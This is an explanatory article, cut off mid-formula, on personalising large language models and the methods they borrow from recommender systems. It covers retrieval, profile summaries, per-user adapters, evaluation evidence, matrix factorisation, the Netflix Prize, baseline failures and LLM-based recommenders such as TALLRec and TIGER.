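# Personalising large language models to individual users: methods, evaluation and the debt to recommender systems

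## What personalising a language model means

Personalising a large language model means making its answers depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. An unpersonalised model draws on the same range of answers for everyone who asks the same question, whatever their tastes, allergies or habits of speech. A personalised system also uses information about the person, such as old emails, past ratings, earlier conversations or just a short description. Recommender systems, which pick films or products for someone based on their past behaviour, have worked this way for decades, and much of the method comes from them. Personalisation has also reached ordinary users, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have some form of persistent memory, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

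A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's billions of numbers, called weights. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Glossary*. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing, usually the developer's standing instructions followed by the user's request. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page for a model released in September 2026, gives a window of one million tokens, roughly the length of *War and Peace* by the same estimate. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which changes the weights. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a person. Similar things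 get similar lists, so a computer can find related passages by arithmetic.

### The definition and the general scheme

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised model as one that produces the most probable response y to a request q given C, the data on the user. It maximises P(y | q, C), whereas an ordinary model maximises P(y | q). C is usually called the user profile and covers anything a system holds about one person. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts this data into four kinds: fixed attributes such as age or occupation, a history of interactions such as purchases and earlier prompts, text the user has written, and recorded choices between candidate answers. Attributes are easy to collect but miss changes in taste. A history is more current but can still mislead, because people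 move on from what they used to like.

The definition excludes some related work. Fine-tuning a model on medical text to improve its answers to medical questions is not personalisation, because it does not draw on the preferences of any particular person or group. Liu and colleagues also exclude role-play, which aims to produce a convincing character rather than to meet the user's own needs.

Zhang and colleagues' general scheme for producing personalised text has four steps, one nested inside the next. With words in place of their symbols it reads:

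answer = M( build( x, select( query(x), D, k ) ) )

The innermost step of the formula turns the request x into a query. The system uses this query to select from the user's data D, where k might be the number of items to fetch. It then combines the original request and the selection into a prompt, and the model M writes the answer. If the selection misses a fact, M never receives it and so cannot use it. The formula as written keeps M the same for every user and puts everything personal in the prompt. Some methods change M instead, so that each user in effect has a slightly different model.

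The survey also describes the system's target. Of all the responses that would be good for somebody, only a small set suits a given user, and two users' sets may not overlap at all. Whether a response belongs to a user's set depends on a function that measures how well it fits that user's preferences. Nobody has that function, so researchers use a measurable substitute, and much of the disagreement over whether personalisation works is about which substitute they use.

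### One request, four routes

Suppose a user has a nut allergy and writes in fragments. She types "dinner idea, 30 min". Her profile holds two years of chats, many of them about quick meals. She mentioned the allergy once, while asking what to pack for a flight.

With retrieval augmentation, the system searches the user's old chats for the ones closest in meaning to the request and adds, say, the top five to the prompt. If she asks for dinner ideas, it will probably find the pasta she liked in March. It may well miss the allergy she mentioned in a message about packing, because that message does not look much like one about dinner. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) make the general point in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that closeness in meaning does not guarantee relevance, and that a remark on a distant subject can still bear on how the system should answer.

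A **profile summary** is a few lines that a model writes in advance from a user's whole history, such as "allergic to nuts, cooks on weeknights, prefers short answers". These lines go into every prompt, so the model always sees the allergy if the summary kept it. Liu and colleagues identify loss of information as a drawback of compression. A summary can also add things the user never said, such as "prefers short answers", which is a guess from the way they type. Zhang, Liu and August sorted 1,225 extracted user attributes that human annotators had marked as uncertain, and found that a little over half were overgeneralisations of this sort, such as concluding from one translation request that somebody is learning French.

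**Per-user weights.** The developer trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter, on her past text and leaves the main model frozen. Nothing about her needs to appear in the prompt. Training picks up repeated patterns best, so the adapter may well learn her clipped manner and her liking for pasta, but it is less likely to learn an allergy she mentioned once. This method also takes more work, since somebody has to train, store and load an adapter for every user. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call fine-tuning the more heavyweight way for users to gain some say over a model.

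**Learned preferences.** The system shows her two suggestions and records which one she takes. From enough of these choices, it can fit a reward model, which scores how much she would like a new answer, and then use the scores to train the language model or to pick among drafts. This method can reveal preferences she never wrote down. For example, she may type in fragments but like recipes with full quantities. However, the system would learn about the nuts only after suggesting a recipe that contains them.

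Zhang and colleagues' survey treats most of these techniques as compatible, and the example suggests why a designer would combine them. A hard constraint belongs where the model will always read it, while a preference such as a taste for garlic can be left to retrieval, which may miss it.

### One person, a group, or everybody

The same survey distinguishes three levels at which a system can adapt. At the user level, it works from one individual's record. At the persona level, it works from a description that many people share, such as "has a food allergy" or "wants explanations a schoolchild could follow". At the global level, it works from what people in general prefer. Standard preference training already does this by pushing the model towards the answers that raters ranked higher. Zhang and colleagues include the global level for completeness but do not count it as user-specific.

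Finer levels of personalisation need more data. New users have no history, a problem known as cold start. The survey notes that many studies exclude users with sparse records, so their results describe people about whom the system already had plenty of data. Personas help with new users, but someone has to decide which groups matter. One compromise in the survey is to use global preferences for new users, a persona for occasional users and individual records for frequent users.

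Whether the fine level is worthwhile depends on how much individuals' preferences differ from the average. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes. The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust after every vote, and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once. The paper concludes that the overall ranking does not represent most individuals' preferences.

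I doubt the second number can bear that much weight.

With 25 votes over about twenty models, each model appears only two or three times, so a single vote can push the fit to an extreme. Even a user who agreed entirely with the crowd could end up with a scrambled ranking. The Elo figure is probably more reliable, though noise must lower it too. People do seem to differ from the average, but these data can't establish by how much.

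### Writing like the user and writing for the user

In the dinner example, a system that had learned to write like the user might answer "pasta. garlic, oil. done." That style would be right for a text message turning down a dinner invitation, but it is not much use for a recipe. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, Salemi and Zamani (2025) say that content generation aims to mimic the user's style and preferences, while information seeking aims to deliver information relevant to that user.

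People confuse imitating a user with meeting the user's preferences partly because imitation is much easier to test. Researchers hide something the user wrote, have the model write its own version, and measure the overlap. LaMP, the benchmark behind much of this literature, includes tasks of this kind, and *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) classifies it under writing assistance, with headlines and email subject lines as examples. Most methods for personalised text still follow LaMP's retrieval approach, according to *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026). Newer evaluations often mix the two aims. The evaluation of *Memorilla* (2026), a memory system for language models, combines LaMP tasks that call for a headline or tweet in the user's style with questions that call for a response to fit the user's preferences.

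Even the survey by Zhang and colleagues conflates text suited to the user with text the user would write. Their example of personalised text is a mental health chatbot that adapts its tone to the user's emotional state. They then propose to judge such text against the user's own writing, where it exists, because the output should approximate what the user would produce. That standard doesn't suit the chatbot, since a person in distress is unlikely to want the reply they would have written themselves.

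There is some direct evidence that users do not necessarily prefer a system whose style resembles their own. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 open-ended chats between people and models. Users who felt that the system talked like them tended to like the conversation better, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. When outsiders judged the similarity on 96 of the chats, the correlations with users' liking were −0.19 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Both results call for some caution, because users gave their two ratings on the same questionnaire, so general goodwill could have raised both, and the outsiders agreed poorly with one another. Still, a benchmark score for style is also an outsider's judgement, so it may not predict what users like. *HumT DumT* (2025) adds that people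 in existing preference data tend to favour the less human-sounding response, which is a problem for any test that rewards closeness to human prose.

Matching a user's style seems to help when the text will appear under their own name. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), style personalisation raised writers' sense of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text they kept by about five percentage points. Even here, though, measured similarity is an imperfect guide to what writers will accept. *PersonalBench* (2026) reports that prompted imitations are further from their target author than random human authors are from each other. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows. By the style metric, the edited drafts remained closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own, but the participants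 still found them authentic and usable.

### Six kinds of evidence

Claims about personalisation rest on six kinds of evidence, and each suits a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers look at | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logged behaviour | Past clicks, purchases or ratings | Can the system predict what this person did next? |
| Held-out writing | Text the user wrote and the model has not seen | Can the system write as this person writes? |
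| Recorded choices | The answer a person picked over another | Can the system tell which answer this person prefers? |
| Simulated users | Personas, usually the work of a model, with known facts and tastes | Does the system find and apply what the profile contains? |
| Studies with real people | Participants' ratings, edits and interviews | Do people find the result better? |
| Services in use | Usage of a live product, ideally in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions | Does behaviour change when the feature is live? |

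Whatever the kind, a gain means little without a non-personalised baseline, the same system run without the information about this user.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a large conference on language processing. All 31 used offline evaluation. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers), and only two ran studies with real end users. LLM judges do not reliably agree with people. In Zhang, Liu and August's comparison, human raters found personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated them as better. Balepur and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had tried a personalised research assistant, then had LLM judges predict how satisfied each person had been. The judges never did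 better than always guessing the most common rating.

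## How recommender systems learn one person's taste

A recommender system has an easier task than a language model in one respect, because it only has to predict which films, products or articles in an existing catalogue a person would like. Researchers can then check the prediction against the person's next rating or click, although a click is a less straightforward check than it seems.

In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe two broad strategies. Content filtering matches people to items by their attributes. For the internet radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar taste, without using the items' attributes. According to Koren and colleagues, it needs no analysts,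 works for any kind of item and is generally more accurate, but it has no behaviour to learn from when a user or an item is new.

### Neighbours

In 1994 Usenet, a network of public discussion boards, had more than 8,000 newsgroups, and almost everyone complained about how much they had to sift through. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described a system that did some of the sifting. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers the system computed a correlation w, which runs from 1 for two people whose scores rise and fall together to −1 for two whose scores move in opposite directions. It then predicted how a reader would score a new article from the scores of those who had already read it:

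prediction = reader's average + Σ w × (other's score − other's average) ÷ Σ |w|

Suppose a reader's average score is 3. Somebody who has always agreed with her (w = 1) scores a new article two points above his own average, and somebody who tends to disagree with her (w = −0.5) scores it one point below his. Both scores suggest that she will like it, and her predicted score is 3 + (2 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 4.7. Because the formula uses departures from each person's average, a generous scorer's ratings can still help predict a harsh scorer's, and vice versa.

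The method assumes that people who agreed in the past will agree again. Resnick and colleagues knew this could fail. Two people might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so the system kept a separate table of scores for each newsgroup. They also cited an earlier study that found very small correlations between five newswire readers. Their own evidence was thin. In a pilot, four people said the predictions came to match their interests fairly closely after a start-up period. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later ran an enhanced version for seven weeks with 250 users and over 20,000 articles.

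Neighbours can also be items. To predict someone's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*, a system can look at how the same person rated films that tend to get similar ratings, such as other war films or other Spielberg films.

### The Netflix Prize and matrix factorisation

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million star ratings that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict hidden ratings with an error at least 10% below that of its own system. The measure was root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance in stars between a predicted rating and the real one. Netflix's system scored 0.9514 and the target was 0.8563, a difference of less than a tenth of a star.

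In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, customers had filled only about 1% of the cells. Two people might have hardly any films in common, which makes it hard to tell whether their tastes are similar.

Matrix factorisation gets round this by giving every user u a short vector p and every item i a short vector q, typically with 20 to 100 numbers each. The predicted rating is their product:

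r̂ = q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Each position in the vectors is a factor. An item's number indicates how much of the factor it has, and a user's number indicates how much the user likes that factor. Nobody fills these in by hand. Training chooses them to make the following sum, taken over the known ratings r, as small as possible:

Σ [ (r − q · p)² + λ(|q|² + |p|²) ]

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions. The λ term penalises large numbers in the vectors, which makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of a few ratings so closely that it predicts new ones badly.

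Here is a small example with three users, four films and one missing rating.

| | War film | Heist film | Period romance | Romantic adventure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose training has so far produced the vectors (2, 0.5) for Ana, (1, 2) for Ben and (0.5, 2.5) for Cleo. The films' vectors, from left to right, are (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 1.5). The first factor looks like action and the second like romance. These vectors reproduce the known ratings fairly well. For instance, Ana's predicted rating for the heist film is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, and she gave it 5. For the film she hasn't seen, the prediction is 1 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.75.

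Now Ana watches the romantic adventure and gives it 4 stars. The error e is 4 − 2.75 = 1.25. Gradient descent, which Koren and colleagues credit Simon Funk with popularising for this task, moves both vectors a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

p ← p + γ(e × q − λp)

q ← q + γ(e × p − λq)

With the step size γ and λ both set to 0.1, Ana's vector becomes (2.105, 0.683) and the film's becomes (1.24, 1.548). The new prediction is about 3.67, much closer to 4.

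The update also changes other predictions. Ana's predicted rating for the period romance rises from 1 to about 1.37, although she gave that film one star, and the next pass through her ratings will pull it back down. Ben's predicted rating for the romantic adventure rises from 4 to about 4.34 because the film's vector has changed. The method is collaborative because Ana's ratings affect the predictions for Ben. Some reward models for language models now give each user a short vector on the same principle.

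Real factors rarely have such neat names. In the Netflix data, Koren and colleagues found that the strongest factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the next from mainstream to quirky independent films. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* had similar scores on both factors, and it took a third to separate them.

Much of the variation in ratings arises because some people rate harshly and some films are widely liked, rather than because a film suits a particular person. Koren and colleagues therefore include an overall average and a correction for each user and item in their model. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average and Joe rates 0.3 below average, the estimate is 3.9 before any adjustment for Joe's taste. A system can become much more accurate without learning what any one person likes, which is one reason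 to compare it with a non-personalised baseline.

### From ratings to clicks

Few people rate things, but almost every service records what people click, buy or watch. These records, known as implicit feedback, are more plentiful than ratings but don't show dislike as clearly as a one-star rating does, because a missing click could mean that the person wasn't interested, never saw the item or would have bought it later.

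Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, explain a flaw in the obvious approach, which labels every item the user has chosen 1 and everything else 0, then trains a model to predict the labels. The items labelled 0 include all those the system might later recommend, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would score every one of them zero and could not rank them. The approach can rank them only with methods that stop a model from fitting its data too closely, such as the λ penalty.

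Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, learns from pairs. It assumes that a user u prefers an item i that they chose to an item j that they did not, and it models the probability of that preference as

P(u prefers i to j) = σ(x_ui − x_uj), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the score that an underlying model, such as matrix factorisation, assigns to a user and an item. Training maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus a penalty on large parameters. If the user chose both items in a pair, or neither, the method makes no assumption about which the user prefers.

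If we use the original numbers in Ana's example as scores, the heist film has 4.5 and the period romance 1. If she clicked on the heist film and not on the romance, the difference of 3.5 means that the model already gives her preference a probability of 0.97, so training on this pair barely changes the model. If instead she clicked on the romantic adventure (2.75) and not on the war film (4), the probability is only 0.22, and the training step is about 27 times as large before the other terms in the update are included. The algorithm draws such triples of user, chosen item and unchosen item at random, because working through them user by user makes learning slow.

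Rendle and colleagues tested the method on purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop and on a sample of the Netflix data without the star values. They hid one item per user and measured how often the model scored it above an item the user had never chosen. On the Netflix sample, the training objective mattered more than the size of the model. Matrix factorisation with 8 factors trained by their method did about as well as the same model with 128 factors trained by a rival method that predicts labels.

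As a demanding non-personalised baseline, they also calculated the best score that any single ranking shared by all users could reach, even one fitted to the test answers. On the Netflix sample this limit was 0.88 out of 1, and simple neighbourhood methods clearly beat it. That is good evidence that people's choices differ in ways a system can learn, but it isn't quite evidence about what they like. With the star ratings removed, a film that someone hated and gave one star counts as a correct recommendation.

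Behaviour is also noisy. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, list clickbait, accidental interactions and position bias (the tendency to click on whatever comes first) as sources of noise. Several people may also share an account. One response is to weight each observation by confidence, since a show that someone watches every week reveals more about their taste than one they opened once. Ratings are noisy too, because the same person may rate the same film differently on another day.

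### New users and new items

Matrix factorisation cannot personalise recommendations for a user who has not rated anything, which is known as the cold-start problem. Without ratings, there are no prediction errors to adjust the user's vector, and if training applies only the penalty, the vector shrinks to zero. With the corrections for popular films and harsh raters in place, each film's predicted rating is then just its average rating, so all new users get the same list until they have rated a few films.

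Koren and colleagues suggest using other information when ratings are missing. The model can learn a vector for each item and each user attribute, such as an age group, then add the vectors for the items a user has browsed and the attributes they have to the user's own vector. A user who has rated nothing but has looked at three war films then starts near other people who look at war films. A new item can similarly start from its description, genre or cast, and a language model can help by processing the description.

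A new item's content helps a system guess who will like it, but somebody still has to try it. GroupLens could not make predictions about an article until at least one person had read it. Readers had an incentive to wait for others' scores. Resnick and colleagues thought that altruism or guilt might lead most people to do their share, but still expected fewer scores than would be best for the group. In the Minnesota pilot, the four participants soon dropped a busy film newsgroup because none of them was willing to read a quarter of the posts. Modern systems can instead reserve some recommendation slots for new or uncertain items and learn from how users respond, though some recommendations will be worse in the meantime.

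### Retrieving first and ranking second

A catalogue may contain more than a billion items, and a good ranking model is too slow to score them all. If the model took a millisecond per item, scoring a billion items would take more than eleven days, while scoring 500 would take half a second.

Large systems therefore work in stages, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025) describes. The first stage retrieves a set of candidates using a method that needs little computation. This is often a two-tower model, in which one network turns the user into a vector and another turns each item into a vector. Because an item's vector does not depend on the user, the service can compute and index all the item vectors in advance. When a user arrives, the service computes the user's vector and finds the items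 with the closest vectors, using an approximate search that is slightly less accurate than an exact one but much faster.

A slower model then ranks the candidates. It can use details that the retrieval stage leaves out, such as the time of day, the device and how this user has interacted with similar items. It may predict several things, such as whether the user will click and how long they will stay. Many services then adjust the ranked list to avoid showing too many similar items.

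Unlike ranking, retrieval should miss as few good items as possible, even if it lets in some poor ones, because the ranking model can discard a poor item but cannot recover a missing one. The dinner example carried the same risk, since retrieval could miss the nut allergy.

### Offline tests and live results

Most research on recommendation uses logged behaviour. Researchers hide part of the record, train on the rest and check how well the system predicts what they hid. These offline tests are cheap and repeatable, and anyone with the data can run them. The Netflix Prize was a large offline test, and Netflix later explained what it gained from the competition.

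Amatriain (2013), in *Big & Personal*, calls rating error a proxy that Netflix chose because it was easy to measure. The team that won Netflix's first yearly prize in 2007 had combined 107 algorithms over more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adapted the two best, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network, to billions of ratings and put them into its live service. A simple blend of the two had an error of 0.88. The ensemble that finally won the $1 million prize blended hundreds of models, and Netflix judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. By then the company was moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched and cared less about predicting their star ratings.

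The contest produced methods that were useful in practice, but most of the work to cut rating error by the last few hundredths of a star went unused, partly because of cost and partly because the goal had changed. Neither reason is evidence that lower rating error made recommendations worse.

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix later tested its algorithms. In a typical offline test, engineers train many versions of an algorithm on data that ends two days ago, have each version rank the catalogue for a sample of members, and check how high it ranked the videos those members have played since. The most promising versions go into an A/B test that runs for two to six months, and Netflix compares how much each group of members watches and how many cancel.

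Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that offline results do not predict A/B results as well as they would like, because an offline test assumes members would have played the same videos whatever the system had recommended. For example, the live system might have shown a member ten titles, of which she played one. A new algorithm would have shown her ten others, including one she would have loved, but the offline test doesn't count that title in the algorithm's favour because she never saw it and so couldn't play it. The offline score becomes less reliable the more an algorithm differs from the one that produced the log, so a conservative change can score higher than a better one.

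Expert judgement does not reliably predict which recommendations will do best with users. Netflix compared two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. One looked more relevant and included the original British series, but the other, which gave more weight to popularity, did better with members.

A/B tests also have limits. If half of its members stay subscribed, Netflix needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in retention. Many changes increase viewing in one part of the service only by taking it from another. Some apparent gains in retention disappear when the company repeats the test. Few academic researchers could run an experiment with millions of people, which partly explains why the field relies on logs.

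### Weak baselines

The offline evidence was also weaker than it looked. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce the results of 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural network for recommending a short list of items. They asked authors for missing code and data and waited 30 days for a response, but could reproduce the results of only seven.

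They then reran those seven neural methods against simple ones: recommending the most popular items to everyone, neighbourhood methods, and random walks through the graph of users and items. They tried 35 settings for each simple method and kept the best, and ran the neural methods at the settings reported as optimal in the original papers. In six of the seven cases, a simple method often outperformed the neural one.

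| Neural method | Data and measure | Neural score | Simpler rival | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collaborative filtering | Pinterest, hit rate in top 10 | 0.872 | Item neighbours | 0.874 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | MovieLens, hit rate in top 10 | 0.712 | SLIM, a linear model | 0.716 |
| Collaborative memory networks | Epinions, hit rate in top 5 | 0.420 | Most popular items | 0.543 |
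| Collaborative deep learning | CiteULike, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | Neighbours by item content | 0.214 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 50 | 0.414 | SLIM, a linear model | 0.400 |

Hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the list, and recall is the share of a user's hidden items that the list contains. Some of the differences are tiny, and 0.874 against 0.872 does not show that item neighbours are better. But the neural methods were far more complex and had been presented as an advance. On Epinions, a product review site, the best system used no information about the user. Mult-VAE was the exception, beating the simple methods by 10 to 20%, although its lead over a well-tuned linear model was small and disappeared on some measures.

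Several ordinary mistakes had produced the apparent progress. Many papers gave too little information about how, or whether, the older methods had been tuned. Some compared a new neural network mainly with earlier neural networks, so a weak method became the standard to beat. In two papers, the code used the test data to choose when to stop training. Another paper, on a method called SpectralCF, came with a test set whose mix of popular items did not look like a random sample. SpectralCF won by a wide margin on that set, but on fresh random splits it did no better than recommending the most popular items.

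*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the work from a small sample of seven papers to 12 reproducible neural methods, and simple methods could beat 11 of them. None of the complex methods was consistently better than existing techniques such as matrix factorisation or linear models. The findings cover research from 2015 to 2018 and do not show that neural networks are useless for recommendation. They also come from offline tests, which have the limits that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe. They do show that a published gain may be due more to a weak baseline than to the new method.

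The results also qualify Koren and colleagues' earlier claim that the Netflix Prize had shown matrix factorisation to be superior to classic neighbourhood methods. The claim was true of predicting star ratings on one large dataset, but well-tuned neighbourhood methods turned out to be strongly competitive at choosing a short list of items.

A popularity baseline can also show when users have little personal taste to learn. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested nine methods on Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are all AI agents. Recommending popular forums beat matrix factorisation with Bayesian personalised ranking, and descriptions of the agents' personas did not help. The paper suggests that agents lack stable preferences. Sparse data may be part of the explanation, because the average agent in the filtered data had used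 only about two forums, which is very little data for learning a vector.

### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

A live recommender trains on a log that it helped to create. Suppose two films are equally appealing, so that half of the people who notice either one play it. One gets a few more early plays by luck, so the system moves it to the top of the page, where 900 of the next 1,000 visitors notice it. The other stays lower down, where 100 do. These visitors add 450 plays of the first film and 50 of the second to the log. If the system learns from these counts without correcting for position, it will estimate that the first film is nine times as appealing and keep it at the top. More data of the same kind won't correct this feedback loop.

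Resnick and colleagues foresaw a version of the problem in 1994. If the first readers score an article too highly, others will read it and bring the score down. But if the first readers score it too low, people who would have liked it may never open it and correct the score. They also recognised that when people read only what one algorithm recommends, their scores are a biased sample for evaluating another algorithm. They therefore planned to ask every participant in their next trial to read and score every article in a common set, including those that no algorithm would have recommended.

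That works for a few dozen volunteers but not for a streaming service. Netflix instead randomises some elements of its homepage. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), the economist Guy Aridor and colleagues at Netflix used this variation to model what members would have watched if the page had shown them something else. In the model's simulations, the current system produced more viewing than random suggestions, a list of the most popular titles, or matrix factorisation like that of the Netflix Prize. Moderately popular titles with a strong niche audience benefited most. The comparison depends on the model being right, but the random variation gives the model information that an ordinary log lacks.

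By Netflix's own measure, personalised ranking spread viewing over roughly four times as much of the catalogue as a popularity ranking shared by all users, so feedback loops do not always concentrate attention on a few hits. The choice of comparison matters here too, because random recommendations might spread viewing even further without pleasing anyone.

A log records what people chose from the options the system showed them. Unless the system randomised some of those options, researchers can't use the log to infer what people would have chosen from a different page. Even with randomisation, they can't tell from choices alone whether people were glad of them afterwards, since someone who watches four episodes in a night may have enjoyed the evening or may regret staying up.

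Gomez-Uribe and Hunt take retention as their best measure. They argue that because members can cancel at any time, keeping them is fairly close to giving them value. Retention reflects months of experience, so it is a better measure than clicks, but people also keep subscriptions for the sake of one series or because they forget to cancel. Faster measures are even harder to interpret. If members start watching sooner, the page may have offered them better choices or told them too little to turn down a bad one.

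## Language models used as recommenders

A matrix factorisation model learns about a film only from people's ratings, whereas a language model's training text probably includes the film's plot, reviews and cast list. Researchers have tried three ways of using language models to recommend items. The simplest is to put a person's history in a prompt and ask the model what that person would like next. The second is to fine-tune the model on records of what people chose. The third is to keep the architecture of a language model but replace its vocabulary, so that it generates short codes for items instead of words.

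### Prompting with a history and candidates

A prompt for Ana, from the earlier example, might contain her ratings, 20 films from an ordinary retrieval system and an instruction to rank those films. This needs no training, and the model can account for wishes that no catalogue has a field for.

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes a system of this kind used by QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. The existing search engine first finds homes that match filters such as price and number of bedrooms. A language model writes a profile of the user from their conversation and past clicks, favourites and visits. One profile mentions a silent street, an east-facing home and easy access to a particular shopping centre. The model then scores each home from 0 to 1, using a prompt that includes statistics such as the candidates' median price for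 comparison. In a live A/B test, the re-ranker raised click-through by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. Housing probably suits the method unusually well, because users explain what they want at length and homes leave the market before many people have interacted with them.

Ntimane and Cunha note that a prompted model's ranking can depend on the order of the items in the prompt and on how often each item appears in the model's training data. A model that isn't restricted to a list of items can also recommend something that doesn't exist.

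*Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines a small language model with a separate model trained on many users' ratings. The language model listed ten films, the rating model predicted how the person would rate each one, and the language model then revised its list. In the paper's worked example, the films that the user had actually rated averaged 3.6 stars in the first list and about 4.6 in the revised one. But the revised list also included "The Terminator (1984): The Winter Soldier (2014)", a mixture of two titles, for which the rating model predicted four stars.

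### Fine-tuning on what people chose

P5, an early system of the second kind, fine-tuned a language model on several recommendation tasks at once. It gave items random ID numbers, which the model's tokeniser split into pieces (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023, *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*). Items 7391 and 7320 might then share the piece "73" although they have nothing in common.

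*TALLRec* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used items' titles and descriptions to turn each record of a user's likes and dislikes into a yes-or-no question. One example lists *The Godfather* as liked and *Star Wars* as disliked, then asks whether the user will enjoy *Iron Man*. The correct answer is "No". Bao, Zhang and colleagues used such examples to train an adapter for LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights.

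The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training examples | Films, best conventional method | Films, TALLRec | Books, best conventional method | Books, TALLRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
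| 256 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Without this training, the language models did about as well as guessing. ChatGPT either refused to answer or predicted that the user would like everything.

TALLRec's advantage over conventional recommenders is evidence about what to do when data is scarce. The conventional methods had only 256 examples to learn from, whereas they usually learn from thousands or millions of interactions. The comparison doesn't establish that a language model would beat a conventional recommender trained on a full interaction log.

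### Turning an item into a short code

A large catalogue may contain billions of items, too many to give each its own token. TIGER, a system from Rajput and colleagues, instead gives each item a semantic ID, which is a short sequence of codes. Similar items tend to share the first few codes.

The system first combines the item's title, price, brand and category into a sentence. A text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, which another network compresses to 32. The system then approximates this shorter vector using a series of codebooks, each a numbered list of vectors learned in training. It picks the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from the item's vector, and uses the next codebook to approximate the remainder.

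Suppose that the vector for a heist film has only two numbers, (7, 4), and that each codebook has two entries.

| Codebook | Vector to approximate | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Closest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7, 4) | (6, 2) | (1, 7) | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Second | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Third | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.9) | (−1, 0) | 1 | (−0.2, 0.1) |

The film's semantic ID is (1, 2, 1). The three chosen entries add up to (7.2, 3.9), close to the original vector. Another heist film might get (1, 2, 2), while a romance's ID would probably start with a 2.

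TIGER has 256 entries in each of three codebooks, which allows about 16.8 million combinations from 768 stored vectors. Two items can still get the same three codes, so TIGER adds a fourth to tell them apart.

A user's history now becomes a sequence of codes, and the model learns to predict the codes of the next item one at a time, just as a language model predicts the next token. For a three-part code z₁, z₂, z₃, the probability of an item is

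P(item | history) = P(z₁ | history) × P(z₂ | history, z₁) × P(z₃ | history, z₁, z₂)

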